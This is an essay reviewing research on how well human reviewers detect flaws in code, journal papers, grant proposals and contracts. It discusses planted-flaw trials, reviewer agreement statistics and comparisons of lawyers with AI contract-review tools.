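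Reviewers might treat code differently just because they know an AI wrote it. Testing this requires showing people the same code with and without an AI label, since AI-written code may also differ in quality from human-written code.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes as they read code, some of it labelled as AI-written. The 32 participants, software practitioners from 20 organisations, each reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all of the code before ChatGPT existed, but in two of the four files a label attributed one or two passages to a fictitious AI tool. The researchers rotated the labels so that each passage was labelled as AI-written for some participants and unlabelled for others.

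An eye tracker records fixations, when the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, the jumps between them. Participants spent longer fixating on passages with the label. The label added about five seconds to a six-line passage that normally took 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to a more complex passage of 25 lines. It made no meaningful difference for very short passages. The length of the saccades hardly changed. Shorter saccades usually mean closer reading, so Khojah and colleagues concluded that people spent more time on the labelled code but were no more thorough.

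That conclusion relies heavily on jump length to measure thoroughness. Someone who reads every line twice makes jumps of the same length as someone who reads it once, but may well catch more. The researchers had planted flaws in the files, but they didn't count how many each person found, and they told participants that they would not assess their performance.

The extra time may not be a reaction to AI either. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the editor highlighted the labelled passage. Fourteen of the 32 participants said they used the prompt in their review, some of them to check the code against it. Participants might have spent just as long on highlighted code shown with a human programmer's instructions.

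In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment with a less conspicuous label. At Microsoft, 447 engineers reviewed the same four short pieces of code, three of which contained planted flaws. Each piece came with a note on whether its author had used AI and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer, and the researchers assigned both labels at random. The AI label had no detectable effect on how engineers rated the code or its author, or on how many comments they wrote. The junior label lowered both ratings but didn't change the number of comments.

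Of these engineers, 98% used AI to write code themselves, which may be why they didn't mark others down for it. Some may also have overlooked the label, as Butler and colleagues did not check whether each person had seen it. They don't report a detection rate, but they mention that some engineers left no comments even on code with planted flaws, which amounts to silent approval if those engineers saw nothing wrong. Partway through the study, the researchers began to require at least one comment per review. In a real workplace, a rule like that would put a comment on every review without making anyone read more carefully.

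Other experiments on labels had mixed results. *Plausible Is Not Enough* describes one by Huang and colleagues in which 37 students accepted changes less often when a label attributed them to a machine, although the machine was an older automatic repair tool. Tang and colleagues asked 28 students to check and repair AI-written code. Those who knew that AI had written it put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better in some respects. Singh and colleagues, with far more participants, found that complexity affected whether developers accepted a revision, but they found no clear effect of the label. The complexity of the code may therefore affect overreliance more than knowing that AI wrote it.

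### How far to trust one approval

Some studies record only whether a reviewer approves a change, and those verdicts vary a great deal even when the change is short. In one test, four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, judged 296 AI-written and 47 human-written pull requests for three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They weren't told which were which. The projects had already accepted all 47 human-written pull requests, but the maintainers approved only 68% of them.

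The human-written changes in the test averaged about 17 lines, so length is unlikely to explain why maintainers rejected some of them. Some of the rejections may have been right, if the original reviewers had missed a flaw or the project's standards had since risen. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally rely on. On average, they rated the human-written changes about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were close calls.

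A 68% approval rate still leaves a lot of room for maintainers to disagree. If all 47 changes were equally good and each verdict were independent, two maintainers would both approve a given change 46% of the time and both reject it 10% of the time. They would agree on 56% of changes, slightly more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. Real agreement is probably higher, because some changes are clearly better than others, but the test did not measure it.

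With this much variation, researchers would need many approval verdicts to measure the effect of length. If making good changes longer lowered their approval rate from 68% to 58%, researchers would need about 360 independent verdicts at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

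## Planted errors in journal papers, and how grant panels judge proposals

By the 1990s, medical journals were planting flaws in papers to test their reviewers. The largest test involved about 600 people, more than any of the experiments on code, and they had three weeks for each paper.

### Three flawed papers at the BMJ

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed the work of 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers planted nine major and five minor flaws in each of three papers, and sent every reviewer all three over the course of the study. The papers reported randomised trials, which assigned participants by chance to different ways of organising clinical work.

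| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major flaws found, out of nine | 2.58 | 2.71 | 3.0 |
| Detection rate | 29% | 30% | 33% |

Reviewers did worse on the minor flaws, catching an average of 0.85 to 1.09 out of five, or 17 to 22% (Houghton 2022, *Keep calm and carry on*).

The weaker reviewers dropped out, so the small rise in flaws found from the first paper to the third doesn't show that reviewers improved with practice. People who reviewed only the first paper found an average of 2.11 of its major flaws, while those who stayed found 2.67. Two of the three groups also received training before they saw the second paper.

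The study's original purpose was to test that training. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a control group got neither. On the second paper, two or three months later, the home-study group found an average of 3.14 of the nine major flaws, the workshop group 2.96 and the control group 2.13, so training helped reviewers find roughly one more flaw. After another six months the gap had narrowed, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for how well reviewers did at the start.

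Other research also suggests that training reviewers helps little, if at all. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* covers ten studies and concludes that training may slightly improve error detection. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports.

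In all three papers, reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, where the procedure doesn't really leave the choice of treatment to chance. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it. Schroter and colleagues say that editors should not expect reviewers to catch flaws in the context of the study, which presumably covers matters such as why the study was needed and how it relates to earlier work.

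One explanation resembles the one Fregnan and colleagues proposed for the missing "break" in their code experiment. Anyone who reviews trials learns to check the randomisation, which is usually described in a single paragraph. But a reviewer who doesn't already know the earlier work may be unable to spot a flaw in the study's context, however carefully they read.

Lack of time doesn't seem to be the reason for the low detection rates. Reviewers spent just under two hours on a paper on average, and nobody stopped them from spending longer. All three groups spent less time on the third paper than on the others, yet they found at least as many flaws in it. (The third paper's flaws may have been easier to find, so this doesn't prove that the extra time on the first two was wasted.)

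An earlier trial at a general medical journal produced a similar result. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers*, planted eight weaknesses in a paper the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight (25%). Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed the number found.

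One group received the paper in the journal's usual way and did not know they were in a study. Godlee and colleagues found no significant differences in performance between any of the groups, so the low detection rate is unlikely to result from volunteers making less effort in an artificial test.

Both trials counted only the planted flaws, so they don't show how often the reviewers objected to things that were fine.

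### Reviewers who stop once they have enough

A reviewer who reports two of eight flaws may have noticed more. Once she has found enough to reject the paper, she has little reason to list others.

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, says she stopped looking for flaws once she had found enough to reject a paper. She was an unwitting participant in a *BMJ* test that used a paper with eight planted flaws. According to Richard Smith, the journal's former editor, none of the 300 reviewers found more than five. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Greenhalgh recalls telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable. She listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reviewers may also have stopped early, and most of their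 reviewers recommended rejection.

Early stopping could explain why reviewers who rejected the paper reported few flaws, but reviewers who recommended publication had no reason to keep quiet about a serious flaw. If early stopping explained the low counts, the reviewers who recommended publication should have reported more flaws than the others, but they reported fewer. In the *BMJ* trial, fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection mentioned the biased randomisation.

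Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues found the same pattern in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), which tested reviewers for an emergency medicine journal with a fictitious paper containing ten major flaws. Reviewers who recommended rejection reported 39.1% of the major flaws, and those who recommended acceptance reported 17.3%. The second figure is imprecise because only 15 reviewers recommended acceptance, but they probably didn't notice many more major flaws than they reported. The 39.1% is better read as a minimum, since Greenhalgh's explanation may apply to many of those who recommended rejection.

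About two thirds of all the reviewers also missed a cross-part flaw: the paper's results did not support its conclusions.

Reviewers who find more flaws will reject more often, so the gap between 39.1% and 17.3% doesn't mean that stricter people are better at finding flaws. Callaham, Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Reliability of editors' subjective quality ratings of peer reviews*, found that reviewers' usual rates of recommending acceptance correlated poorly with the number of flaws they caught in a fictitious paper. Editors' ratings of the reviewers predicted that number better, with highly rated reviewers reporting twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones.

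Reviewers can also reach different verdicts when they find about the same number of flaws. In the trial by Godlee and colleagues, reviewers who didn't know who had written the paper found about as many weaknesses as the other reviewers, but their odds of recommending rejection were about half as high.

Conversely, reviewers may find fewer flaws in a paper only because they like its result. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), summarises an experiment by Emerson and colleagues with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals. Each reviewer read one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the treatment appeared to work. Reviewers found more errors in the version where the treatment made no difference and gave its methods lower scores, although the methods sections were identical.

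Despite the low detection rates, the *BMJ* reviewers usually reached the right verdict. Even in the untrained control group, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper. But the paper had nine major flaws to find. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of catching each flaw, independently of the others, she will catch at least one of the nine about 95% of the time. If the paper had only one serious flaw, she would miss it 71% of the time. Two independent reviewers would both miss it about half the time, and three would all miss it 36% of the time.

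Schroter and colleagues note that the *BMJ* does not normally send its reviewers papers as bad as these. A high rejection rate for a paper with nine major flaws is therefore little evidence that reviewers would catch a single major flaw in an otherwise sound paper.

Stopping early is also a problem when the author can revise. If an author had been given Greenhalgh's three flaws and fixed only those, the next version might have looked much better but would still have contained the other five. An AI system could produce that version within minutes.

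### Contradictions in a published trial

In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) avoided the problem of early stopping by asking readers only to find errors, not to decide on publication. They used the report of a real trial of a stem cell treatment for heart failure. They planted no errors, because the published report already contained at least 39 discrepancies, which they defined as two or more statements that cannot all be true.

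Many of these errors could be found with arithmetic alone. The paper reported that 18.1% of the 200 patients in the control group had a certain condition, which would be 36.2 patients. A measure of oxygen use fell from 1,546 to 1,539, a change of −7, but the paper gave the change as −29.3. The paper also recorded check-ups for some patients after they had died.

The researchers recruited 260 people at conferences and workplaces in seven countries and asked them to look for discrepancies in the paper's tables and figures. On average, readers found 4.7% of the 39 discrepancies, or fewer than two each. Of the readers, 62% found none and 82% missed the easiest one. Nobody noticed that, according to the paper's numbers, a patient must have scored about −25 on a heart failure scale that has no negative values.

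This detection rate is much lower than in the other tests, and the participants probably account for part of the difference. Half of them were medical students. Readers took a median of 20 minutes, about half a minute for each discrepancy, and had little to gain by continuing. Only 30% said they had looked for discrepancies in both of the main tables. Many had been thinking about what the results meant instead. Even readers who had published research and spent at least the median time found only 11.5% of the discrepancies.

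Cole and colleagues also scored generously. If a reader pointed out one impossible percentage in a table, the reader got credit for all of those in the table. The total of 39 discrepancies is a minimum. The researchers knew of 37 after long study of the paper, and their participants found two more.

The two statements in a discrepancy may be in the same table or many pages apart, so not all discrepancies are cross-part flaws. But readers have to compare the two statements to catch any of them. People who spent more time found more discrepancies, although the correlation was weak, at 0.22.

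### Long papers, appendices and proofs

These trials tested reviewers on articles chosen or written for the purpose and didn't vary the length, so they can't show whether reviewers would do better with shorter papers or worse with longer ones. They do show that reviewers miss most flaws even when they have one ordinary paper and as much time as they want, so a journal that receives longer papers can't assume its detection rate was high to begin with.

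Evidence about longer material is mostly indirect. Cole and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that reviewers rarely notice problems in tables and figures, but reviewers might skim those in a paper of any length. Machine learning conferences such as ICML limit the main text to about eight pages but allow long appendices, which reviewers don't have to read. Proofs and experimental details often end up there, even though readers of the published paper have to rely on them.

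The best-known proof that referees could not fully check is Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Hales submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics* in 1998, with roughly 250 pages of text and a large amount of computer code and data. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years, then reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of the computer calculations. The journal published it anyway. Hales later led a project that verified the whole proof by computer.

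The referees had unusual expertise and far more time than a normal review allows, but they ran out of energy before they finished checking the proof. It was too long, and its calculations were too dense for a person to follow step by step. The case is still useful because the referees said what they had not checked, which a reviewer who approves a 60-page paper after reading 15 pages seldom has to do.

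### Agreement between grant reviewers

Grant panels judge plans rather than finished work, so the flaws they miss are harder to identify. A study may fail because the plan was flawed or because a reasonable but risky idea did not work out. Researchers therefore usually measure whether different reviewers give the same application similar scores.

The standard measure of agreement between reviewers is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. It ranges from 0, when a reviewer's score is unrelated to which application she read, to 1, when scores vary only because the applications do. By convention, 0.75 counts as good.

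Individual reviewers come nowhere near that. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, cite figures for a single reviewer of 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. Averaging several reviewers' scores cancels out some of the differences between them. If one reviewer's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* reviewers is

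R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.26, the Austrian figure, three reviewers together reach 0.51, and it takes nine to pass 0.75. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate from the range of published figures that a funder would need six to fifteen reviewers per application. That may be too few, because *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (2021) gives almost the same figures for the National Science Foundation but describes them as the reliability of averaged scores. If that description is correct, a single reviewer is less reliable than the calculation assumes, and a funder would need more of them.

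Hesselberg and colleagues also analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders and found average reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. Only 3.1% of the disagreement came from reviewers who consistently disagreed with their colleagues, so replacing them would do little to reduce it. About a quarter came from some applications dividing reviewers more than others, and more than half remained unexplained.

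The data did not include application length. The closest substitute is the amount of money requested because, as Hesselberg and colleagues point out, small requests probably come with shorter applications. Agreement varied little with the amount requested. But large requests may also go to more experienced reviewers who take longer, which could hide an effect of length.

Pier and colleagues (2018) studied how well grant reviewers agree in *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*. They recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research in the United States, with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. Two scores for the same application were no more alike than two scores for different ones.

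However, NIH had funded all 25 of those applications, some after a second attempt. The intraclass correlation depends on how much the applications differ, so it will be low when all of them are good, even if reviewers can easily tell a good application from a bad one. Pier and colleagues showed that reviewers could not rank strong applications consistently, but did not test whether reviewers would all have spotted a hopeless one.

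*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) checked how often two reviewers scored an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding cut-off. They agreed on 81 to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35% of the best ones. Much of this gap comes from where the cut-off lies. Fundable scores ran from 1.0 to 1.9 and unfundable ones from 2.0 to 5.0, so a small difference of opinion about a strong application could easily put the reviewers on opposite sides. Measured in points, reviewers differed more about the poorer applications.

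*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, however, found high agreement among reviewers for a European Union fellowship and training programme, where about three experts scored each proposal. They already agreed in their independent assessments, before they met.

None of these figures measures accuracy. Suppose an application contains eight flaws, and two reviewers both find the same two and give it the same score. They agree perfectly, but together they have found only 25% of the flaws. If each had found a different pair, their scores might have differed, but together they would have found 50%. Hesselberg and colleagues similarly warn that very high agreement can mean reviewers are too alike to catch what the others miss.

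A funder that wants consistent scores might therefore choose a different panel from one that wants to catch flaws. In the Norwegian data, reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members did. That seems a drawback if the aim is a stable ranking, but it would also be expected if specialists notice different problems.

### Shorter applications

In 2010 NIH cut the main research section of its standard grant application from 25 pages to 12. Few reviewers are likely to see a larger change in length, but researchers learned little from it about how length affects reviewers' ability to catch flaws. The new limit applied to everyone at once, which left no comparison group, and NIH had introduced a new scoring scale only months earlier. Nobody had counted the flaws in the old applications or the new ones.

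A shorter page limit may also make proposals denser. If an applicant makes 50 claims that a reviewer should check, a 25-page proposal has two per page and a 12-page proposal has more than four. The reviewer of the shorter proposal has fewer pages to read but just as much to check, with less explanation to help her. If the applicant cuts half of the claims instead, the reviewer has less to check, though some flaws may remain in the plan without appearing in the proposal.

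A Dutch experiment is more informative because it randomly varied what panel members saw. In *Do Grant Proposal Texts Matter for Funding Decisions?* (2024), Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt worked with the Dutch Research Council on a competition for early-career grants of €800,000. Half of the panel members received each applicant's CV and full proposal, and the other half received the CV and a one-paragraph summary. The researchers detected no difference in how the two halves ranked the applicants.

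Panels apparently reached the same decisions with much less to read, which could support the case for shorter proposals. The result is less reassuring about whether panels catch flaws. A person with only a summary can't find a mistake in the detailed plan, so if the full proposals contained serious mistakes, panel members who had the full text either missed them or did not let them affect the ranking. Alternatively, few of the plans may have had serious flaws, or the flaws may have been spread too evenly among the applicants to change their order. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, because nobody knew how many flaws there were.

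### More applications, and limits on them

AI has made applications much quicker to write, so their number could grow even if their length stays the same. NIH responded by limiting each investigator to six applications per year, starting in September 2025. It said some researchers had been submitting very large numbers, possibly with the help of AI, including one who had submitted more than 40 in a single round. NIH also said it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's own ideas.

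A limit like this stops extreme cases but has little effect on a general increase in applications. Suppose 990 investigators submit one application each and ten submit 20 each, for a total of 1,190. A limit of six each reduces that to 1,050. If AI then makes it easy for the 990 to submit two each, the total rises to 2,040 without anyone exceeding the limit.

(NIH has separately proposed a cap on how many grants one person may hold at the same time, the subject of NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026). That is a rule about awards rather than applications, although people who already hold the maximum would presumably apply less.)

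Judging by recent counts, the number of proposals can rise quickly. The European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, part of the programme whose reviewers had once agreed so well, received 17,058 applications in 2025, about 65% more than the year before. AI is one possible cause, but cuts to research in the United States also made European fellowships more attractive that year.

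Changes in how funders spend their money can have a similar effect. *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* (Berg, 2026) discusses NIH's move towards paying for several years of a grant upfront. In the short term, this means NIH can fund fewer new grants, and researchers whose chances have fallen may apply more often, with or without AI. A rise in applications therefore doesn't show how many an AI system wrote.

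Some funders have begun to reduce the number of proposals that people read. According to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026), AI rejected half of the applications to a cybersecurity funding call before anyone saw them. The call was backed by UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body.

If the same reviewers then spend the same total time on the remaining half, each application gets twice as much attention. In the fixed-time model, that would raise a detection rate of 45% to 70%. But the gain depends on keeping all the reviewers' hours, and a funder might be tempted to cut them to save money. The gain also doesn't account for sound applications in the rejected half, which no person looked at.

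### A planted-flaw study for grants

Researchers could test grant reviewers the way the *BMJ* tested its own. They would first need flaws that independent experts agree on, rather than matters of judgement about which idea is more promising. A budget might pay for 40 patients when the statistical analysis assumes 400. A timetable might have the team analysing blood samples in the first year and collecting them in the second. Both of these cross-part flaws would be serious in a real application.

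A test of length could compare a six-page version of a proposal with a twelve-page one, keeping the flaws and the time per page the same. The extra pages would need real material at the same density, since reviewers could easily skim padding. A third group could read the long version in the time allowed for the short one, which would show how much of any decline in detection came from lack of time. Some reviewers should also receive versions without planted flaws, to check for false alarms.

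The researchers would have to ask reviewers to keep listing flaws after deciding on a score, or Greenhalgh's objection would apply again. Most applications should contain only one or two serious flaws, because nine would make the right verdict too easy to reach.

If 30% of reviewers caught a single flaw in the short version and 20% caught it in the long one, such a study would need about 290 reviewers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two main groups would then total about 580 people, slightly fewer than the *BMJ* recruited.

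## Tests of lawyers reviewing contracts

Lawyers who review a contract look for terms that could hurt their client and for missing protections. They often work from a playbook, a checklist of what the client requires and what it will refuse. They also have to check that definitions, numbers and cross-references agree throughout the document. When this is the last check before signing, they call it scrubbing.

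*Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test of AI models on contracts with planted contradictions, illustrates such flaws with court cases. In Perini v. Greate Bay, a construction contract had no clear limit on liability, which exposed one side to a multi-million-dollar award. In Fetch v. Touchstream, the contract allowed "fifteen (30)" days to fix a breach. In Coinbase v. Suski, two agreements between the same parties had conflicting rules for settling disputes.

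An attentive reader can catch "fifteen (30)" because the two numbers are side by side. The Coinbase conflict was a cross-part flaw, like the misordered values in the jEdit experiment, because each agreement could look fine alone. Contracts are prone to cross-part flaws because lawyers define a term once, often on the first pages, and rely on that definition throughout. Missing protections are hard to notice because there is no wrong line to find, so a reviewer has to know to look for them.

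### Reviewing with a list of issues

The best-known test of lawyers came from LawGeex, a company that sells AI for contract review. In *Artificial Intelligence More Accurate Than Lawyers for Reviewing Contracts, New Study Reveals* (2018), LawGeex announced that 20 experienced corporate lawyers had averaged 85% accuracy on five confidentiality agreements totaling 153 paragraphs, and its software 94%. Senior academic lawyers wrote the model answers, according to Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers*. Individual lawyers scored between 67% and 94%, according to the World Economic Forum's *This AI outperformed 20 corporate lawyers at legal work* (2018).

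The lawyers had short contracts and ample time. The agreements were two to five pages long and totaled 18 pages, according to an extract from LawGeex's report on the site Best Practice AI. The lawyers had four hours to identify 30 legal issues, such as arbitration and indemnification, according to a Mashable article quoted by the blog beSpacific. That allowed about 13 minutes a page. Even the fastest lawyer, who finished in 51 minutes, averaged nearly three minutes a page.

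The 85% is not a detection rate. As Prism Legal points out, it is an F-measure, which combines the detection rate *R* with the precision *P*, the share of reported issues that are correct:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

A lawyer with an F-measure of 85% could have caught anywhere from 74% of the issues, if she raised no false alarms, to all of them, if 26% of her reports were false alarms. The average detection rate could therefore lie at any point in that range, and was probably near 85% if misses and false alarms were about equally common.

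Even 74% is far above the 25 to 33% of major flaws that reviewers caught in medical journals' tests. But the lawyers had an easier task, because they were checking very short documents for a set list of issues, while the journals' reviewers had to work out for themselves what might be wrong with a paper.

Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues at Onit, another seller of legal software, tested lawyers on longer documents in *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024). They used ten real procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand, each with a playbook of standards and a description of the parties. Senior lawyers decided whether the contract met each standard and marked the passages that determined the answer, and their majority view became the answer key. Junior lawyers and staff at outsourcing firms that handle routine legal work then did the same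 task.

| | Junior lawyers | Outsourced reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 85% | 82% |
| Reported issues that matched the key | 88% | 93% |
| Relevant passages located | 54% | 67% |
| Average time per contract | 56 minutes | 201 minutes |

Even with a checklist, both groups missed about one issue in six. They were much worse at finding the relevant passages, so they must often have reached the right verdict without pointing to the text the senior lawyers relied on. Some of these mismatches may only reflect disagreement about which of several clauses matters most.

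The outsourced reviewers spent 3.6 times as long on each contract as the junior lawyers and detected no more issues, though they located more of the passages. The two groups also differed in training, so this doesn't show that extra time is useless.

The answer key is uncertain. Martin and colleagues measured consistency within each group with Cronbach's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement. The senior lawyers scored lowest, at 0.72, so experienced lawyers may disagree about some of the "missed" issues.

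The outsourced reviewers scored exactly 1 for agreement with one another, yet they missed 18% of the issues, presumably the same ones. A client who paid for a second outsourced review would therefore have learned nothing new. Complete agreement is odd for people working separately, and they may have conferred.

The AI results in both tests are out of date. In the Onit test, the model that was best at detecting issues, a 2023 version of GPT-4, caught 91% of them and raised more false alarms than either human group. The human scores are less dated, since lawyers still review contracts in much the same way.

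### Short contracts and long ones

No published test seems to have compared how well lawyers review short and long contracts while keeping the flaws and the time per page the same. Martin and colleagues left out confidentiality agreements because they are usually too short to be a demanding test for AI. That was reasonable for their purpose, but including them would have allowed a useful comparison between short and long contracts.

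Their contracts were not very long either. One of the AI models they used could take in only about 16,000 tokens (roughly 12,000 words), including the instructions and the playbook, so the contracts were probably no longer than about 25 pages.

The junior lawyers' F-measure on these contracts was 86%, almost the same as the 85% that LawGeex reported for agreements of two to five pages. But the two tests had different lawyers, issues and answer keys, and any of these could have hidden a decline in performance with length, so the similar scores don't show that length makes no difference.

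Vals AI, which evaluates AI systems, used much longer documents, of 100 to 900 pages, for some questions in its February 2025 comparison of lawyers and legal AI tools. The lawyers had two weeks to answer and thought they were doing ordinary work for a client. They scored 71% at extracting information from documents, 70% at answering questions about them, and 80% at redlining (marking up a contract with proposed changes). An AI system graded the answers against reference answers from law firms.

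These averages combine short and long documents, so they don't isolate the effect of length. The questions also told the lawyers what to look for. Headings or a search function can help someone find the assignment clause in a 900-page document, but they aren't much help in checking whether any two of its clauses conflict.

### The final check before signing

*ContractScrub* (Bang, Fielding and colleagues, 2026) is a test of the final check, using contracts with known errors. Experienced lawyers prepared the contracts by hand. The errors include misused defined terms, incorrect references and inconsistent language. For example, a contract might define a "Closing Date" but later give the buyer ten days from an undefined "Completion Date", so the reader can't be sure whether the two dates are the same.

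The main score on *ContractScrub* is macro-average recall, which is the detection rate for each category of error, averaged so that rare categories count as much as common ones. According to the abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, only one AI model scored above 0.60. In the version that Bang and colleagues posted in August 2026, one model reached 0.75, perhaps because they had added a newer model. The top model still missed a quarter of the errors in the average category.

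Bang and colleagues call the models' performance surprisingly poor, but neither abstract gives a score for lawyers, so it is unclear whether a person would do better. The abstracts also don't give the length of the contracts, beyond describing scrubbing as work on long documents.

Until lawyers who haven't seen the answer key take the same test, the nearest human figures come from other kinds of checking. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a paper on spreadsheet errors, reports that proofreaders catch about 85 to 95% of misspellings that don't form a word, but only about 70% of those that form a different word, such as "love" for "live". An incorrect cross-reference is more like a misspelling that forms a different word, because "Section 7.3" looks as plausible as "Section 7.4". It may well be harder to catch, since a reader can often tell from the sentence that "love" is wrong but has to turn to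 Section 7.3 to see that the reference is wrong.

Spreadsheets may be a closer comparison, because their formulas, like contract clauses, refer to other parts of the document. People working alone found 50 to 60% of the errors planted in spreadsheets, according to the same paper. We can only guess whether lawyers checking a contract would do about as well.

*A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) tested only AI models, but its design would also suit tests of lawyers. It used four documents, including a software licence and development agreement, each with four planted contradictions between distant sections. It also included a clean version of each document to count false alarms.

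### Errors in signed contracts

Some flaws remain in contracts even after every review is finished and the parties have signed. Spellbook's *Humans Hallucinate Too. 60% of SEC-Filed Contracts Contain Errors* covers 3,019 signed contracts that more than 500 public companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission since 2005. Spellbook, which sells AI tools for lawyers, found 3,661 issues in about 60,000 pages. It classed 94 as high-risk, meaning they made the agreement substantially worse for at least one party.

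Three contracts give convincing examples of flaws that escaped review. A loan agreement gave the borrowing limit as $1,560,000 in words and $1,750,000 in figures. The terms of a technology company's bonds said that interest would start on the day the bonds matured, thirty years after their issue, so read literally they would never earn any. A purchase agreement required the parties to take every dispute to court in Texas, and the text immediately after that required them to settle every dispute by arbitration. The last two errors might have been expensive.

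The total is less convincing than the examples. Spellbook identified the issues with its own AI tool, set to report fewer issues than usual, and calls the total a minimum. The total is a minimum only if nearly all the reported issues are real, and Spellbook doesn't mention in its account of the method that lawyers checked a sample for false alarms. Spellbook says it counted only objective mistakes, but its definition of an issue includes ambiguities and clauses that "may not work as written", which are often matters of judgement.

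Spellbook also has a commercial reason to find many errors. *Introducing Proofread* (Stevenson, 2026) uses the 60% figure to promote the company's new proofreading tool.

Errors in signed contracts, like later bug fixes in code, show only what reviewers missed, so even a perfect count could not give a detection rate. Spellbook's total comes to about 1.2 issues per contract. Reviewers would have caught 90% of the issues if the drafts had contained 12 each, but only 39% if the drafts had contained two each.

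Drafts probably contain many problems. LawSites (2025) describes a contract-drafting test in which human lawyers produced a reliable first draft only 56.7% of the time. But an unreliable draft could have one error or twenty, so this result doesn't show how many problems a draft typically contains.

For the same reason, Spellbook's counts don't show that human review has failed to improve in 20 years. Spellbook found 1.15 issues per contract in filings from 2005 to 2009 and 1.29 in those from 2020 to 2024, but reviewers may have improved while the drafts got longer or messier.

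Spellbook attributes some of the errors to length and complexity. It found 15 high-risk issues per 100 note purchase agreements (contracts for buying a company's debt), compared with three per 100 contracts overall. However, Spellbook doesn't adjust these rates for length. The average contract in the study was about 20 pages long. If note purchase agreements averaged 100 pages, they would have the same number of high-risk issues per page as contracts overall, and reviewers could have been equally accurate on both.

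### Sentences that are hard to hold in mind

The way lawyers write contracts can also make them hard to review. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022), in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, analysed about 10 million words. According to MIT News, they compared contracts with newspaper articles, film scripts, academic papers and other kinds of writing. The contracts had far more rare jargon, passive verbs, unusual capital letters and centre-embedded clauses (clauses placed in the middle of other clauses).

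An invented example is "The Supplier may, if the Customer, having received notice under Section 4, has not paid, suspend delivery." The reader has to remember "may" through two conditions before reaching "suspend." A plainer version is "The Supplier must first give notice under Section 4. If the Customer then does not pay, the Supplier may suspend delivery." It has 21 words instead of 17 but is easier to follow.

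In an experiment with 108 people, Martínez and colleagues found that readers, even experienced ones, remembered and understood less of a contract excerpt when it contained these features. Centre-embedded clauses reduced memory of the text more than the other features did. The researchers attributed much of the difficulty to the load on working memory rather than to unfamiliar legal ideas.

The number of things to check per page is an incomplete measure of density. Both versions of the supplier clause contain the same conditions, but the first makes the reader hold more of them in mind at once.

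The experiment measured memory and understanding, but did not test whether readers could catch flaws. Someone who has half forgotten a clause on page 3 will probably be worse at noticing that page 40 contradicts it.

A follow-up study found that lawyers also had more trouble with this style than with plain English, and Gibson told MIT News that they "overwhelmingly always wanted plain English". Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don't Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* attributes the style's survival largely to convenience and tradition, since lawyers save time by copying from templates. Copying can also create cross-part flaws, because a clause from an old contract may contain section numbers and defined terms that don't match the new one.

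### How much lawyers think they have found

The tests so far measure what lawyers missed, but not whether they knew they had missed something. Blair and Maron (1985) measured both in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, but the lawyers they studied were searching for evidence rather than reviewing a contract.

The lawyers were defending a company in a large lawsuit and had a searchable database of nearly 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages. Two of them wrote requests for information, and two paralegals turned these into keyword searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for more searches until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents.

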